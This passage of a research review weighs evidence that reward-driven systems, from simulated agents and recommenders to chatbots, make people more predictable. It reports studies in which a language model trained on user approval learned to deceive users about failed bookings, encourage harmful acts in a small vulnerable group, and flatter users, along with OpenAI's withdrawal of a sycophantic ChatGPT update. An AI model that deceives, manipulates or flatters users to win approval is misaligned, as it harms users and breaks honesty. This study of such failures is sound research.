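A commercial system's task usually prevents it from withdrawing completely. A social media feed, for example, would earn no clicks without readers. But it could still withdraw partially by losing its least predictable readers, much as the simulated news site ended up with visitors of a single type.

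Withdrawal also works less well for an agent that keeps track of things it can't see. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a goat that wanders out of view. An agent that minimises surprise only in what it observes can ignore the goat. An agent that also tries to keep its beliefs about the rest of the world steady can't, because the goat could be anywhere. It does better by finding the goat and building a fence around it.

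Rhinehart and colleagues tested this in a simulation with an empty room and a busy one, where coloured particles moved about until the agent stopped them. Three kinds of reward led to different behaviour:

- An agent that minimised surprise in its observations often hid in the empty room.
- An agent that was rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them, but left them moving.
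- An agent that was rewarded for keeping its beliefs steady found the particles and stopped them.

The third method also found and shot monsters in Doom. It works only if the agent's model represents the moving things, so the researchers trained a separate explorer to find them. They warn that if an agent like this were released among living things without safeguards, it might learn to "trap or destroy them", unless it estimated that cooperating would leave it less uncertain.

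These were simple games, and a particle, unlike a person, can't resist or leave. But the results weaken the dark room objection on the point that matters most to the argument about people, because they show that a system can reduce its uncertainty by looking away only if its model of the world is poor.

Furutanpey and Dustdar propose a reward that avoids the dark room without built-in preferences. It is the information an agent expects to gain about how its world works, minus a penalty for noise that no further learning would remove. The agent explores while it has something to learn, and afterwards prefers actions with less variable results. If it dealt with people, it would presumably study them first and then seek less variable results, which might mean changing them or dealing with someone else. So far they have tested the reward only in two small worlds, a maze and a field of butterflies.

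### Keeping a partner's strategy fixed

In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for keeping another agent's behaviour steady. Their example is a volleyball player whose teammate sometimes dives for a ball that lands between them and sometimes holds back. It is simpler for the player to step back every time, so that the teammate learns to take the ball, than to learn exactly when the teammate will dive.

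In their set-up, a robot meets the same partner many times. The partner follows one strategy during a meeting and may change it before the next, depending on what the robot did. The robot can't observe the strategy. The method, which they call Stable Influencing of Latent Intent (SILI), has three parts:

1. A neural network takes the record of the last meeting and produces a short code for the strategy that the partner will use next. Nobody tells the network the right answer. A second network has to predict the robot's rewards and surroundings from the code, so training the two together makes the code capture whatever about the partner affects the robot.
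2. The code depends on what the robot did last time, so the robot can learn which of its own actions lead the partner to which strategy.
3. The robot receives a reward for keeping the partner's strategy the same.

The total reward is

*R* = (1 − β) *R*_task + β *R*_stable

where *R*_stable is minus the distance between the codes for two successive meetings. In most of the tasks the researchers sorted the codes into categories, so that *R*_stable was 0 if the category stayed the same and −1 if it changed. With β at 0 the robot cares only about its task, and with β at 1 only about stability. They normally set it to 0.5.

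Unlike SMiRL, SILI penalises every switch in the partner's strategy. If a partner uses each of two strategies half the time, SMiRL's model eventually gives each a probability of one half, so the reward is ln 0.5 whether or not the partner has just switched. In the experiments, SMiRL often failed to stabilise the partner.

Wang and colleagues ran seven simulated tasks. In the first four, the robot had to get close to a partner hiding somewhere on a circle. They compared SILI with several other methods, including an "oracle" that could see the partner's strategy.

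| Task | What keeps the partner's strategy fixed | How SILI did |
|---|---|---|
| Circle with three hiding places | Ending the meeting outside the circle | As well as the oracle |
| Circle with eight hiding places | The same | Better than the other methods without the oracle's information |
| Circle with hiding places anywhere | The same | Learned to stabilise the partner, as the oracle did |
| Circle where the stable hiding place is further away | The same | Settled on the distant place, while the others chased the partner between nearer ones |
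| Overtaking a slower car | Passing on the left, early enough for the other driver to react | The only method to avoid every collision |
| Robot arm reaching for the partner's chosen object | Ending with the arm raised | As well as the oracle |
| Following a speaker's directions to a goal | Taking a detour past the speaker | Better than every other method, including the oracle |

The oracle did equally well without keeping its partner still, both with three hiding places and in the robot arm task. For the robot, stabilising the partner was a substitute for knowing what the partner would do. This fits the earlier point that a system gains less from changing people when it can already predict them.

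In the speaker task, by contrast, the oracle observed which code the speaker was using but still had to learn what each message meant, and the code kept changing before it could. A steady partner therefore helped even a learner that observed the partner's current strategy, by giving the learner more time to work out the best response.

One of the other methods also modelled its partner's changing strategy but was rewarded only for the task. In the speaker task, it began to stabilise the speaker after about 1,250 meetings, but stopped because this reduced its task reward in the short term and it had not yet learned to benefit. SILI began at about 250 meetings and continued. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, both learners had an incentive to stabilise the speaker, but only SILI, which had the extra reward, kept pursuing it. This is weak evidence on whether a system would learn to stabilise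 others without being rewarded for it, since it comes from a single simulated task.

The robot's behaviour also depended on β, which set the balance between the two rewards. With three hiding places, the robot learned to stabilise its partner once β reached about 0.4, and did best at its task with β between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8, it kept the partner still but did not approach it.

Wang and colleagues give conditions for the method to work. The robot must be able to do something that leaves the partner's strategy unchanged. The partners in these tasks were all simple programs written to respond in a way that made this possible. Stabilising also shouldn't reduce the robot's task reward in the long run if the strategy the partner settles on allows at least as much reward as any other. In most of the tasks, all the partner's strategies were equally good for the robot.

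The second condition concerns only the robot's reward, so it would be satisfied even if the partner settled on a strategy that was perfect for the robot and terrible for the partner. In volleyball, the robot and its partner want the same thing, so a fixed division of labour helps both, just as a rule about which side of the road to drive on helps all drivers. But the partner hiding on the circle is modelled on someone trying to escape, and the same method traps it.

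### Steadier office workers, in simulation

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applied SMiRL to electricity pricing in an office building. Electricity is expensive when demand is high and supply is short. A controller could set different prices for workers at different hours, so that they charged their laptops when power was cheap. The researchers were preparing for an experiment in a real office, but all the workers in this study were simulated.

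Each day, the controller sets hourly prices and observes how much electricity the workers use. Its main reward is for reducing the building's bill. Arnold and colleagues added a SMiRL reward for keeping the workers' use similar from day to day. If *x* is the use in a given hour, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for that hour on the days so far, the reward for that hour is

−ln σ − (*x* − μ)² / 2σ²

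If workers normally use 10 units at three o'clock with a standard deviation of 2, the controller gets a reward of −0.69 on a day when they use 10 units and −2.69 on a day when they use 14. With a standard deviation of 1, the 10-unit day would give a reward of 0. The controller therefore gains when use is close to normal and when it varies less from day to day, and reducing that variation makes the workers more predictable.

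The controller with the extra reward learned its best prices in about 50,000 steps, while an ordinary one took about 110,000. Bills ended up equally low under both, but the workers' use was steadier throughout with the extra reward. A weight of about 0.12 on that reward worked best. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference, and at 0.25 or more the controller did worse than the ordinary one, possibly because it explored too little.

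Each step is one day, so 50,000 steps would take 137 years in a real office and 110,000 would take 301. A controller couldn't learn this way from a single group of workers. It would have to do most of its training in simulation, where it would learn only how simulated workers respond.

The workers also became steadier with the ordinary controller, but later, even though it wasn't rewarded for this. One likely reason is that the controller stopped experimenting with prices as it learned, and people who face the same prices every day have less reason to change what they do. If so, a system can make people's behaviour more regular just by behaving more regularly itself.

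The workers moved their electricity use to just before the expensive period, creating a new peak there, rather than spreading it over the cheap hours. This worked well for the building, but it would strain the grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues argue that the controller did what it was rewarded for, because the reward didn't account for strain on the grid. The reward also left out any inconvenience to the workers.

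### What happens with real people

Wang and colleagues had tested their method almost entirely in simulation when they published it. In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) tried it on people. A robot arm pushed four coloured blocks across a table to different distances, and a person stacked them into a tower. The robot was rewarded when the blocks ended up in a particular order, which the participants didn't know. The researchers told the 18 participants to build from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in. Each participant built 35 towers with one of two versions of the robot.

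The robot did badly with SILI. It often left all the blocks at about the same distance, which gave people no clear order to follow, so they built more or less random towers. The other version used the new method, RILI, which learns from several kinds of partner and works out which kind it is facing. It learned to steer people towards a target tower through how it spaced the blocks. The participants also had instructions about how to respond, so the robot had to discover a rule more than change anyone's habits.

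A robot can also adapt to people as they change. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) describes a study in which a robot had to build the same tower as each of 11 participants, who could choose their blocks however they liked. With an algorithm called RILI, the robot matched them more often than with a method that assumed a fixed pattern of change. People can therefore keep changing as they like if the robot adapts well enough.

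People who are free to respond as they like may also stop cooperating. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had participants drive a simulated car near an autonomous one that was rewarded for slowing them down. The autonomous car moved into their path, on the assumption that they would always give way, and at first many did. Over 36 encounters, 45 online participants became more likely to pass it, and 10 people using a steering wheel and pedals learned to anticipate and avoid it.

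The researchers then designed a drone that planned for this. It had to cross the path of people carrying blocks across a room, and it was rewarded for crossing quickly and for keeping people uncertain about what it was trying to do. It switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 crossings with each of 11 people, it spent much less time backing away than a drone with a fixed rule. That measure depends partly on the drone's own rule for giving way, so it may overstate how much people's behaviour differed. In a later study, 20 people drove alongside a car that modelled how they would adapt, and it also kept more of its influence over them than cars using earlier methods did.

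Sagheb and colleagues found that a system that treats people's responses as fixed can lose its influence over them within a few dozen encounters, so a system can't count on steadying people permanently. But one that accounts for people adapting can keep its influence for longer, and the drone did this by making itself harder to predict.

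## Whether recommendation platforms have made their users more predictable

In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes platforms that billions of people were already using in 2019, so evidence from real users can count for or against him. His account holds only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Do the algorithms count rewards over a long enough period to gain from changing somebody?
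2. Do their recommendations change what people want?
3. Do those changes make people more predictable?
4. Is the gain from more predictable users the reason the algorithms recommend what they do?

Most studies of real users concern political attitudes, and so bear on whether recommendations change people. Hardly anyone has measured predictability itself.

### A simpler explanation

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion that Freitas-Groff started in 2021, a commenter called reallyeli offered another explanation for extreme political content in feeds. People click on it, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. They may then become more extreme and click on more of it. On this account, the algorithm radicalises people, but it would recommend the same content even if that content didn't change anyone's views.

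Suppose a feed can show an angry political video, which 50% of viewers click on, or a calm one, which 40% click on. A myopic learner shows the angry one. A far-sighted learner does too, unless showing it would reduce later clicks. Seeing a platform recommend angry videos therefore gives no reason to prefer Russell's explanation.

Freitas-Groff gave a reason to expect these immediate clicks to outweigh any gain from changing people. A feed would probably have to recommend many videos over a long period to change someone's preferences, and each video could get clicks of its own. If a hundred angry videos get ten more clicks than a hundred calm ones, and the change they cause adds another two clicks later, the ten immediate clicks would be enough on their own for the learner to favor the angry videos.

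Another commenter, Sam Clarke, thought it didn't matter whether an algorithm radicalises people "intentionally". That is fair if the question is whether platforms do harm, but the distinction matters for predicting what better algorithms will do. If Russell is right, a more capable learner will get better at changing people, whereas if the rival explanation is right, a more capable myopic learner will get better at finding what people click on now.

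The two explanations make different predictions about recommendations that lose clicks at first. reallyeli suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item that many people click on and one that fewer people click on but that polarises those who do. A platform could build a full experiment around this by randomly assigning users for a year to one of two recommenders, one rewarded for the next click and the other for all clicks over the year. The rival explanation predicts that both will show about the same amount of extreme content. Russell's predicts that the recommender rewarded for the whole year's clicks will accept fewer clicks early on to make later ones easier to get, as the simulated recommender did when it showed right-wing articles to left-wing users.

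A recommender that gives up early clicks isn't necessarily making its users more predictable, because a far-sighted one might do that to help people discover something they enjoy. The platform would also have to measure how predictable its users are. Freitas-Groff proposed exposing only one of two groups to a recommender, then putting both in the same environment to see which is more predictable. For example, both groups could get the same random selection of items for two weeks, and researchers could fit a new model to each group and compare the errors. The selection has to be the same because someone whose feed contains only football will have a very regular history whatever his tastes are.

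No platform appears to have published an experiment like this.

### How far ahead the algorithms count

Most recommenders seem to be myopic. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) states that companies almost invariably train these algorithms on short-term measures, because long-term outcomes are hard to measure and hard to trace to particular recommendations. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) still describes immediate feedback, such as clicks, as the typical target.

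YouTube is an important exception. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that the company was using to pick candidate videos from a catalogue of millions. The system has the combination of features that Russell expects to cause trouble. It uses reinforcement learning to maximise a user's total reward over a series of interactions, with later rewards discounted, and it keeps a running representation of the user's state.

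However, the training only partly corrects for its reliance on records of what earlier recommenders showed people. It credits each recommendation with the rewards that followed, but it doesn't account for what the new program would do at later steps or for the different states its users would reach. Chen, Beutel and colleagues left this out because it makes the learning signal extremely noisy. The program can still learn that a particular video tends to lead to more viewing later, but it would be harder for it to learn a plan in which ten recommendations increase viewing only if it makes all of them. Matveev and colleagues restored part of the correction and got higher estimated rewards, but they tested this on recorded data from a music service, not on live users.

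In games and robotics, researchers avoid the problem by training programs in simulation. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, concludes that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on accurate simulators, but the YouTube team considered it unworkable to simulate its users realistically.

A separate YouTube team tested a longer horizon at the next stage, where the system ranks the candidate videos (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019, *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*). The team replaced the existing ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of total engagement over a user's later visits, up to an undisclosed number of days. The new ranker had the same inputs and structure as the old one, which made the comparison fair, and over three weeks its users had longer sessions. The team didn't examine whether those users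 had changed or the ranker was just choosing better videos.

Spotify has described the recommender with the longest time horizon. Maystre and colleagues built it to estimate how likely a listener is to form a lasting habit with each podcast. People often don't stick with the shows they are most likely to try, so its recommendations differ from those of a system that considers only immediate engagement. In one test, people spent 81% more time over 60 days listening to podcasts that the system had recommended to them. Spotify now uses the method for hundreds of millions of listeners.

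This is a real example of the feed described at the beginning of the argument, which gave up a few clicks to start a habit. A person who listens to the same show every week is presumably easier to predict, but she may simply have found a podcast that suits her. The engineers also told the system to look for habits, so it didn't discover them as an unexpected way to get clicks.

Other companies have reported smaller steps. *RecoMind* describes a system that counts rewards until the end of a viewing session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a recommender, tried at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, that assigns value to the long-term relationship between a viewer and a creator.

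| Test | Rewards counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Ie and colleagues | Engagement over an undisclosed number of days | Longer sessions over three weeks |
| Spotify, Maystre and colleagues | Listening habits over months | 81% more listening from recommendations |
| A video platform, *RecoMind* (2025) | The rest of the session | 8.85% more videos watched, in a test on 40 million users |
| Kuaishou, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value* | A viewer's long-run dealings with a creator | 0.131% more watch time and 0.021% higher weekly retention |

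A system that uses reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily take account of rewards far in the future. Kuaishou tested OneRec on its main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says the system uses reinforcement learning to match users' preferences. According to Matveev and colleagues, that training brings OneRec's recommendations into line with a model that scores items, and doesn't optimise long-term reward.

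A myopic learner can also serve a long-term goal, because people choose what to train it on. Netflix trains its recommender on signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which it selected as stand-ins for whether subscribers will stay. Since at least 2018, some platforms' algorithms have counted results far enough ahead to gain from changing people, but probably not most of those that Russell had in mind.

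### Whether recommendations change what people want

Chen herself told a conference that YouTube could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content (quoted in Ditum, 2019, *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*). According to Ditum, the aim was to broaden people's tastes so that they would watch for longer. That supports Russell's view that platforms benefit from changing people, but broader tastes would normally make someone harder to predict.

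Ditum also retells the story of Caleb Cain, a young man whom the New York Times had profiled. He went from liberal views to far-right YouTube videos and then to left-wing replies to them, but he watched dozens of videos a day throughout.

Researchers have studied YouTube more systematically by giving automated accounts viewing histories and recording what it recommends next. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 such accounts for their 2023 paper *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as they followed more recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. The share from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, grew but never exceeded 2.5%.

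An account that always follows recommendations doesn't show what a person would have watched without them. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Their bots first replayed real people's viewing histories. Some bots then continued with what the person actually watched next, while others followed only recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, especially when they had started from the histories of heavy partisan viewers. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 moderate videos.

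These results are more consistent with a system that follows viewers' demand than with one that pushes viewers towards extremes. Munger argues in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful* that supply also mattered, because once YouTube had worked out that somebody wanted politics but not television clips, it could only recommend the kind of political video that existed. However, the audits came too late to test Russell's claim fully. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, and nobody can now audit the earlier system.

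Bots also have no preferences to change, so testing whether recommendations change people's preferences requires experiments on people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four such experiments by Naijia Liu and colleagues, with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube and adjusted YouTube's real recommendations to be either balanced or heavily slanted. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy, although participants used the site only briefly.

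Experiments on social media feeds have lasted longer. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of consenting users with chronological ones. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Their 2023 paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, reports that users with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms, but their political attitudes were no more or less polarised after three months. In a companion study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,000 users, with no measurable effect on how extreme their views were.

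More recent experiments on X did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

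Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), they report that switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made them use X more and moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching people the other way had no comparable effect, partly because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

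That asymmetry is a problem for the reassuring results from Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away for three months from people who had been using it for years, so they would have missed any effects that persist without it.

Even so, a change of opinion isn't necessarily a change of preference, and preferences are hard to measure. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly form their preferences when someone asks about them, and that choosing something can make them like it more, mostly when their preferences were weak. Clicking on an item in a feed can therefore strengthen a user's taste for it, even if nobody designed the feed to have that effect.

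### Narrower, more alike or more predictable

None of the political experiments measured whether people became easier to predict. Someone who moves from mild liberal views to mild conservative ones may click just as erratically as before. Studies of what people watch, read and listen to come closer, but they usually measure either how varied each person's choices are or how much people resemble each other. If ten people each watch only one programme, and no two watch the same one, each person's choices are as narrow as possible but the group has no choices in common.

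*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), by David Holtz and colleagues, describes an experiment on Spotify in which some users got podcast recommendations based on their music and others got podcasts that were popular with people like them. Personalisation increased podcast listening by 29%. It reduced the variety of each person's podcasts by 11.5% but increased the variety across all users by 6%.

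People's choices may also narrow without any help from a platform. MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a university, has no profit to gain from predictable users. A 2014 study, described in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023), found that its users saw a slightly less varied selection of films over time, and that the decline was smaller among those who followed the recommendations. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) offers an explanation based on a simulation. If people don't know how good unfamiliar items are, they stay close to what they already like, and recommendations can counteract this while making different people's choices more alike. Simulations don't always show that last effect. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), users grew more alike with data from Amazon but not with data from the music site Last.fm.

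In the largest experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other got every improvement that engineers released during that time. The improvements reduced the concentration of viewing on the most popular titles by 1.2%, mostly to the benefit of moderately popular ones. People with the improved recommender also watched 1.2% more distinct titles and 0.37% more hours.

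One measure in the study depends on how well Netflix predicts what people will watch. Each time someone starts a title from the Netflix homepage, the title scores 1 divided by its row number, so a title in the top row scores 1 and a title in the fourth row scores 0.25. The average score was 0.1% higher with the improvements, so Netflix had become slightly better at putting what people wanted near the top. A better recommender could achieve this without any change in the subscribers, and that is the more obvious explanation. Both groups also had a sophisticated recommender throughout, so the experiment can't show what years of using one have done to subscribers.

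Rystrøm designed the closest published test of the theory that companies make people predictable by making their preferences harder to change. He used 51 million ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018 and a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which works in roughly this way for a reader of thrillers:

1. Add up the reader's ratings of thrillers in each period, giving more weight to books that are more typical of the category. This is the reader's revealed preference.
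2. Work out a normal range from recent periods, from two standard deviations below the average to two above it.
3. When the reader's preference goes from above the range to below it, count this as a change of preference.
4. Add up the preferences recorded in between. The larger the total, the more rating it took for the reader to show that her tastes had changed.

After adjusting for how many ratings people gave, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades. He rightly says this is not a "smoking gun". Ratings are only a small part of what Amazon's recommender uses. There was no comparison group, so changes in the range of books or in the kind of people who rate them could have caused the rise. The measure covers only people who rated more than 20 books and whose preferences changed, about 51,000 out of some 15 million.

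The last restriction is a particular problem for a test of predictability, because the analysis would have excluded any readers whom Amazon had made so predictable that their preferences never changed.

A more direct measure does exist. Physicists developed it to study people's movements, and others have since applied it to shopping and recommendations. It starts from the entropy *H* of a person's history, in bits. If the person chooses between *N* options, the best accuracy that any algorithm could achieve, Π, satisfies

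*H* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

With two options, the last term is zero. A reader who chooses between football and gardening at random has an entropy of 1 bit, so nobody can predict more than half of his choices. If he chooses football nine times in ten, his entropy is 0.47 bits and the limit is 90%. This limit is very close to predictability in the strict sense, although it is based only on the information in his history.

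Researchers have used the measure to compare people. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that users who mostly choose popular items tend to be more predictable than users who choose more obscure ones. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) cites a finding that shoppers are more predictable in the long run than in the short run. It also says there has been very little work on predictability in recommender systems.

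No published study seems to have measured how predictable people were before and after they used a recommender. The central factual part of Russell's claim is therefore untested. Spotify's result on podcasts suggests that personalisation can narrow what people choose while they are seeing the recommendations, but nobody has offered those people a neutral selection to see whether the narrowing lasts.

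### Effects that short experiments would miss

The lack of evidence may reflect researchers' limited access to platforms more than the platforms' actual effects. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan argues that phenomena such as rabbit holes arise from users and algorithms influencing each other, and that researchers are not close to fully observing these feedback loops. He blames immature methods and a lack of access to platforms. Companies hold the necessary records but have little reason to publish a finding that they had made their customers more predictable.

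The effects could also be slow. Suppose that using a feed raises the highest possible accuracy of predictions about its users by one percentage point a year. That would be a large change over ten years, but less than 0.2 points in a 60-day experiment. Outside researchers with 5,000 participants would very probably miss a change that small, though Netflix, with over eight million, could detect it if it looked. A company could want even a small gain, given that Kuaishou reports a 0.021% increase in retention as a success.

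Experiments on individuals also miss collective effects. When Guess and colleagues changed some people's feeds, everyone else's feeds stayed the same, and so did the incentives of the politicians and journalists who posted in them. If algorithms have made public life more polarised by rewarding certain kinds of posts, that would have affected both groups in the experiment.

These are good reasons not to treat the null results as a refutation, but they help Russell less than they may seem to, because whatever hides an effect from researchers can also hide it from the algorithm. An algorithm that counts rewards over a session or a few days isn't rewarded for changes that take years. It may well cause such changes, but only as a side effect, as the rival explanation holds. Noise also makes long-term effects hard to learn. Maystre and colleagues found that even substantial, lasting changes to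 recommendations are often impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation in large tests, and they compare learning the long-term effect of one recommendation to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifelong health. Spotify's system could learn such effects because its designers built in the assumption that the benefits come through habits with particular shows. In their illustrative tests, this assumption reduced the data required by a factor of up to 120,000. No platform has described building in a similar assumption about political views or predictability.

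Companies can get around part of this through A/B tests. By keeping whichever versions retain more users, they could over years come to favour recommenders that make people more predictable, much as population-based training did on the simulated news site. This is probably the most plausible form of Russell's claim about existing platforms. To test it, a company would have to keep some users on an old recommender for several years, then compare how well a new model could predict their choices and everyone else's from the same neutral selection of items.

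## What conversational AI and learned models of choice do to people

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a platform's algorithm is rewarded for. In an experiment, researchers can set the objective themselves and compare people who interacted with the system with people who did not. They have done this with simple games, personal advice, political persuasion and AI-assisted writing. Most of these experiments measured whether people moved towards the system's target, and few measured whether people's behaviour became less varied, which would make them more predictable in the strict sense.

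### Steering choices in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program can use a learned model of human choice to control what people choose. They worked in three stages:

1. They trained a small neural network on records of people playing a game. It learned to predict each player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far.
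2. They trained a second program, by reinforcement learning, to steer this model towards a chosen target. Training the program directly on people would have taken far too many games.
3. They let the second program steer new participants.

In one game, the player repeatedly picks one of two squares and sees a smiley face if the choice wins a cent. Before each round, a program decides which squares will pay, in order to get the player to pick one target square as often as possible. But it must assign exactly 25 wins to each square over the whole game. The 157 participants picked the target square on 70% of rounds on average, although equal numbers of wins might suggest an even split.

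The program managed this by controlling which wins people saw. Suppose a player has just won several times on the left, and the model gives a 90% chance that he will pick left again. If the program places a win on the right, that win counts towards the 25, but nine times in ten the player will never see it. The program saves the left square's wins for rounds when he is likely to pick left.

This worked much better with an accurate model of the player. In simulation, a program that had learned to steer a model of human players got it to choose the target on 76% of rounds. A version that had learned to steer a standard learning algorithm reached 58% against the same model of humans. That supports the first step of the argument about predictability, that modelling people helps a system whose score depends on them. The program also saw each real choice before planning the next round, so it didn't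 have to predict a whole game.

In another game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. It put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average over 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random.

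The last game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and handed some of it to a partner, played by the program. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the program decided how much to give back. When trained to maximize its own earnings, the program gave back a lot in the early rounds, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner who repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version to make the two players' totals equal, and it reduced the gap between them.

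In all three games, a system directed real people toward a target, but the effects on predictability differed. In the game with two squares, someone who picks one square 70% of the time is a little easier to predict than someone who picks each half the time, since the noise falls from 0.25 to 0.21. In the key-pressing game, the program made people slightly less predictable, because it raised the share of errors, the unusual response, from 2.7% to 3.3%. In the trust game, the greedy version benefited from large investments, whether or not they were regular. The researchers chose the target in each game, so the results don't show that a system would choose to make people predictable on its own.

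### Chatbots trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a language model learns when nobody tells it to manipulate anyone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, collected a thumbs up or thumbs down from each, trained it to produce more of what the users liked, and repeated the process.

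The model learned different tricks in different settings:

| Setting | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Users tell a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage them |
| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Users are unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them tried it |
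| Users ask political questions that give away their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users sensible, so that only a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them. Doing so gets the most approval, because a chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%, and one that encouraged nobody would lose the approval of the 2%.

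Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data didn't help much, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the total. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often reduced the problem, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to subtler attempts to discourage users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change, because a model that treats 98 users in 100 properly will look fine on average.

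These results come from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic. The results also don't show users becoming less varied. The model found users who were already easy to exploit, and it never changed a user from one conversation to the next. Most of the training counted only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried counting up to ten, which might have rewarded a model for making users easier to exploit later, but the training was too unstable to increase the harm much.

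A milder version of the problem has appeared in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believed that together these changes had weakened the signal that was limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is evidence that training on approval can push a deployed model towards pleasing people, but not that the model singled out vulnerable ones.

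Many users notice when a chatbot flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025. Some people tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, which it praised. Others pretended that their own work was someone else's, or put the same question to a rival chatbot. Many found the flattery irritating and wrote instructions to stop it. But people who were isolated or dealing with trauma often wanted the affirmation, and some described becoming dependent on it. The researchers searched for posts about flattery and related subjects, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common any of this is among ChatGPT's users.

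If the people who dislike flattery leave or switch it off, a larger share of the ratings will come from people who like it. Training on those ratings would favour flattery even more, and the users as a group would be easier to please even though no individual user had changed. The simulated news site lost its less predictable readers in a similar way. It is not known whether this has happened with chatbots.

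Sycophancy could also affect what individuals do. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that language models gave more sycophantic personal advice than people did, and that sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in a conflict. A chatbot that takes someone's side in every quarrel might make her less likely to change her position, and so more predictable. Yet users on Reddit complained that ChatGPT reversed its answers when they rephrased a question. Anyone who relied on those answers might become less consistent.

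### Political persuasion and how long it lasts

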